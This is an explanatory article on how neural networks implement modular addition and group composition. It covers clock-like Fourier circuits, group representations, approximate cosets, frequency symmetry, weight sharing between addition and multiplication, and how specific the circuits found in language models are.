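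Giving the two inputs separate phases also avoids the weak spot. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer with independent random phases for a and b, and their sum as the readout phase, adds correctly modulo an odd prime with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. The difference between the phases varies from neuron to neuron, so no pair of numbers is in every neuron's weak spot. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for idealised networks in which square waves replace some or all of the cosines.

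### From clocks to groups

Modular addition is a special case of composing the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a polygon or the reorderings of five objects, in which combining any two gives another in the set and each can be undone. Rotations of a 12-sided polygon combine the same way hours add on a clock. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks learn one method for composing the elements of any finite group.

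The proposed method uses representations, which are tables that assign a matrix to each group element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their composition. Rotations have a different representation for each frequency, with 2 × 2 matrices made of the sines and cosines described above. The 120 reorderings of five objects have a representation called the sign, which assigns each reordering a single number, 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The "standard" representation of these reorderings uses 4 × 4 matrices.

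The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for a and b.
2. Multiply them.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix of c's inverse and add up the diagonal entries.

The sum in the last step is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For rotations, the sum equals 2·cos(α + β − γ), so the scheme covers modular addition.

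The sign shows in miniature how a ReLU neuron can multiply. If x and y are each 1 or −1, then

ReLU(x + y) = (1 + x + y + xy)/2.

The neuron's output contains the product xy, and the readout has to cancel the other terms. According to this formula, x, y and xy should each account for a third of the variation in the neuron's output. Chughtai and colleagues measured 33.3% for each in the seven neurons that handled the sign in their main network. Of the remaining neurons, 119 handled the standard representation and two never fired.

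Removing parts of the computation gave further support. When the researchers deleted the product of the standard matrices from the hidden layer, the test loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the terms that depend only on a or only on b made no difference. Replacing the relevant neurons with exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%, which is consistent with the trained values being imperfect copies of those entries.

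To test whether circuits recur across networks, Chughtai and colleagues trained feedforward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds each. The groups included addition modulo 113 and 118, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the reorderings of five and of six objects. All the networks used the algorithm, but they didn't all learn the same representations. Fifty feedforward networks trained on the reorderings of five objects most often learned the sign and the standard representation, but some learned others, and the number of representations also varied. Transformers used fewer representations than feedforward networks, although they had more weights.

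The researchers had expected networks to tend to learn representations with smaller matrices. The sign representation usually came first, but some networks learned 5 × 5 matrices where 4 × 4 ones would have been enough. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than another of the same size that performs better for the same total weight. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality, since the networks learned different circuits from a common family.

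### Approximate cosets

Other researchers also disagreed about the common family. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say that Stander and colleagues found circuits built on cosets, not matrix multiplication, in networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions. McCracken and colleagues think this refutes the general algorithm, and propose another description meant to cover the coset circuits, the clock and the pizza together.

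A coset in modular addition is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by some divisor of the modulus n. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the remainders on division by 3 are 0 and 2, so the answer has remainder 2 and belongs to the coset {2, 5, 8, 11}. The remainders on division by 4 are both 1, so the answer also belongs to {2, 6, 10}. The answer is 2, the only number in both sets. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that this method gives a single answer when the divisors have no common factor and multiply to n.

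The method fails for a prime such as 59, which has no suitable divisors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets. Each frequency has a step size d that moves a number only one place on that frequency's circle. With n = 59 and k = 12 the step is 5, because 12 × 5 = 60 is one more than 59. An approximate coset around c is a run of numbers spaced by this step, such as c − 10, c − 5, c, c + 5 and c + 10. These numbers are far apart in ordinary order but close together on the circle, so the neuron responds to them almost equally. Each frequency gives a different run, and the right answer is where the runs overlap.

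Their theorem covers neurons whose incoming weights are cosines of one frequency, with a separate phase for each input and the sum of the phases in the readout. It states that such neurons fire on approximate cosets in the first layer and on linear combinations of these cosets in later layers. But the definition of an approximate coset allows runs of almost any length, and a cosine is always positive on an unbroken half of its circle. Most of the theorem's content is therefore already in the assumption that the weights are cosines, which the experiments have to confirm.

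A second theorem estimates how many frequencies a network needs. For randomly chosen, equally weighted frequencies, the number required for a clear gap between the scores of right and wrong answers grows with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, the formula gives four frequencies for at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores below the right one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 5,900, it gives eight. Most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained with n = 59 used three to five frequencies.

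McCracken and colleagues trained feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers on addition modulo n, using many settings and both prime and composite n. In the feedforward networks, test accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the neurons' preactivations in every layer with fitted sine waves. In transformers, the fits for later layers also needed waves in the sum of the inputs, a + b. The number of frequencies a network used closely followed a logarithmic curve in n. With n = 66, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets.

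Unlike the other architectures, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned layer before it used about n/2 frequencies, nearly all that exist. Adding either a hidden layer or a trainable table of input values reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues do not know why. They tested only modular addition, so their claim about other groups is a conjecture based on the work of Stander and colleagues.

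*On the geometry and topology of representations* expresses a similar idea geometrically. Two circles, one for each input, together form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. According to its hypothesis, clock, pizza and feedforward networks all compute the same map from the torus to a circle, through different intermediate steps. Any network that starts from circles and answers correctly must compute this map, so we can learn little about the neurons in between from the hypothesis alone.

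Representations are still part of the debate, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes them theoretically for arbitrary finite groups. The two descriptions may also be compatible, since different explanations of one network can pass the same tests.

### Why the frequencies vary

Some of the variation between networks follows from the symmetry of the task. Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 2 modulo 59. If a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so relabelling leaves the table of correct answers unchanged. A wave with frequency 12 in the new labels has frequency 24 in the old ones. Random starting weights and randomly chosen training pairs do not favour either labelling, and neither do the usual training algorithms. The same argument works for every other multiplier, so over many runs all 29 frequencies must be equally common.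 Yip and colleagues found them spread roughly evenly.

By the same argument, training can favour one feature over another when no relabelling that preserves the group operation turns one into the other. With n = 66, no such relabelling turns a frequency with exact cosets into one without them. For permutations of five objects, none turns the sign representation into one with 4 × 4 matrices. Training does favour one over the other in both cases.

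There are 23,751 ways for a network that adds modulo 59 to use four of the 29 available frequencies. If we count sets as equal when a relabelling turns one into the other, 819 remain. Two such networks can therefore differ in a way that relabelling cannot remove.

The minimum circuit has a little of this freedom, since it can carry either input, but every version contains a difference detector. In modular addition, the recurring part is a template rather than a neuron with fixed weights. The template has a wave in the incoming weights and a matching wave in the readout, but its frequency and phases can vary. Searching two weight matrices for matching rows would therefore miss it, even after normalisation.

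The training method also affects how concentrated the circuit is. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on addition, subtraction and multiplication modulo 31, using a participation score that is lower for more concentrated circuits. For multiplication, a rule that evens out the circuit raised the score from 0.43 to 0.99 and left test accuracy at 99.9%. For addition, the score rose from 0.60 to 0.99, and accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. The experiments are small, with three seeds per rule, but they show that networks can reach high accuracy with more or less concentrated circuits.

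### Adding and multiplying in one network

Multiplication modulo a prime can use the same template as addition. As *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) explains, every nonzero number is a power of a single number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from exponent 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 4, add their exponents, 2 and 4, to get 6. The powers repeat every 6 exponents, so 6 is equivalent to 0 and the answer is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. A network can therefore place the numbers on a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and add angles as before. Zero is not a power of 3, so it needs separate treatment.

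*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports features of this kind in networks trained to multiply modulo 97. The same template therefore appears in both addition and multiplication, but the weights for one can't be reused for the other. A table whose values form a smooth wave in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 becomes irregular when rearranged in the order of the exponents. Sharing neurons between the two operations may therefore bring little benefit in a network that learns both. To compute modular polynomials, which mix multiplication and addition, the same paper joins separate expert networks for the two operations. This construction solves some polynomials that standard networks fail to learn from examples.

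In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested how many weights two operations share. They trained a network to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specifies the operation. The feedforward version had five layers of 2,000 units. Once the network was nearly perfect, they froze its weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, aiming to preserve addition with as few weights as possible. They then trained a second mask for multiplication and counted a weight as shared if both masks kept it.

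The masks shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it needed all of addition's weights, the shared weights would make up only 26% of all the weights in use. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied more on what happened when they deleted weights.

| Weights kept | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
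|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the addition mask | 100% | 0% |
| All except those in the addition mask | 13% | 69% |
| Only those in the multiplication mask | 1% | 100% |
| All except those in the multiplication mask | 20% | 17% |

With only the addition weights left, the feedforward network usually added even when the input specified multiplication. The two operations therefore depend on partly different weights, but removing the weights for either one impairs the other.

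The two operations can share weights without sharing a circuit. Both have to read the same digits and write to the same outputs, so shared weights near the input and output may only pass numbers along. Even shared weights that compute something can serve different functions, as in the identity and absolute value circuits.

A second experiment shows that the reverse mistake is also possible. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The network could have used one addition circuit for both sums if it had learned to direct each pair to it. The feedforward network received one pair at a time during the mask tests, so the two sums could not interfere. But the masks barely overlapped. Deleting the weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum to 20% and left c + d at 94%. The network had learned addition twice, which is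 closer to recurrence within one network than to sharing. The masks do not show whether both copies use the same method.

As a check, the researchers edited a trained network so that both sums passed through the same hidden weights, and their method correctly found almost complete sharing. They concluded that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike.

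The masks may still understate how much a large network could share between the two sums. When the researchers deleted only the hidden weights needed for one sum, leaving the first and last layers intact, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both. The hidden layers evidently contained several subnetworks that could each do the computation. A mask identifies one sufficient set of weights, so two masks may differ only because they contain different redundant copies.

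### Circuits shared by unrelated tasks

Language models also seem to represent numbers as points on circles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts research that found several circles at once in models that do ordinary addition, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods all divide 100, which suits decimal numbers. But a general model does much besides arithmetic, so a part that contributes to addition may also contribute to its other tasks.

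Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. They divided each model either into components (attention heads and whole feedforward blocks) or into single neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The task's circuit was the set of parts selected in at least half of the examples.

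They then asked two questions. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one example to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They used two methods of estimating effects, which gave these results:

| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
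| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points | 0.7 and 5.4 | 29.4 and 26.8 |

Component circuits were therefore consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them feedforward blocks. A block of thousands of neurons can contain separate circuits for several tasks, so a shared block is much weaker evidence of a reused circuit than a shared difference detector is. Alternatively, these blocks may perform operations that every task needs.

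The circuits found depended as much on the method as on the task. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of these methods found for different tasks overlapped more, with an average of 0.56. Anyone comparing circuits from studies that used different methods could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in the model.

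These results weaken one common argument for reuse. In the earlier study of GPT2-Medium, 78% of one circuit's attention heads also appeared in another task's circuit, and this was interpreted as a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that such studies did not check whether unrelated tasks would share as many components. When they ran this kind of check, addition gave the best result. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.
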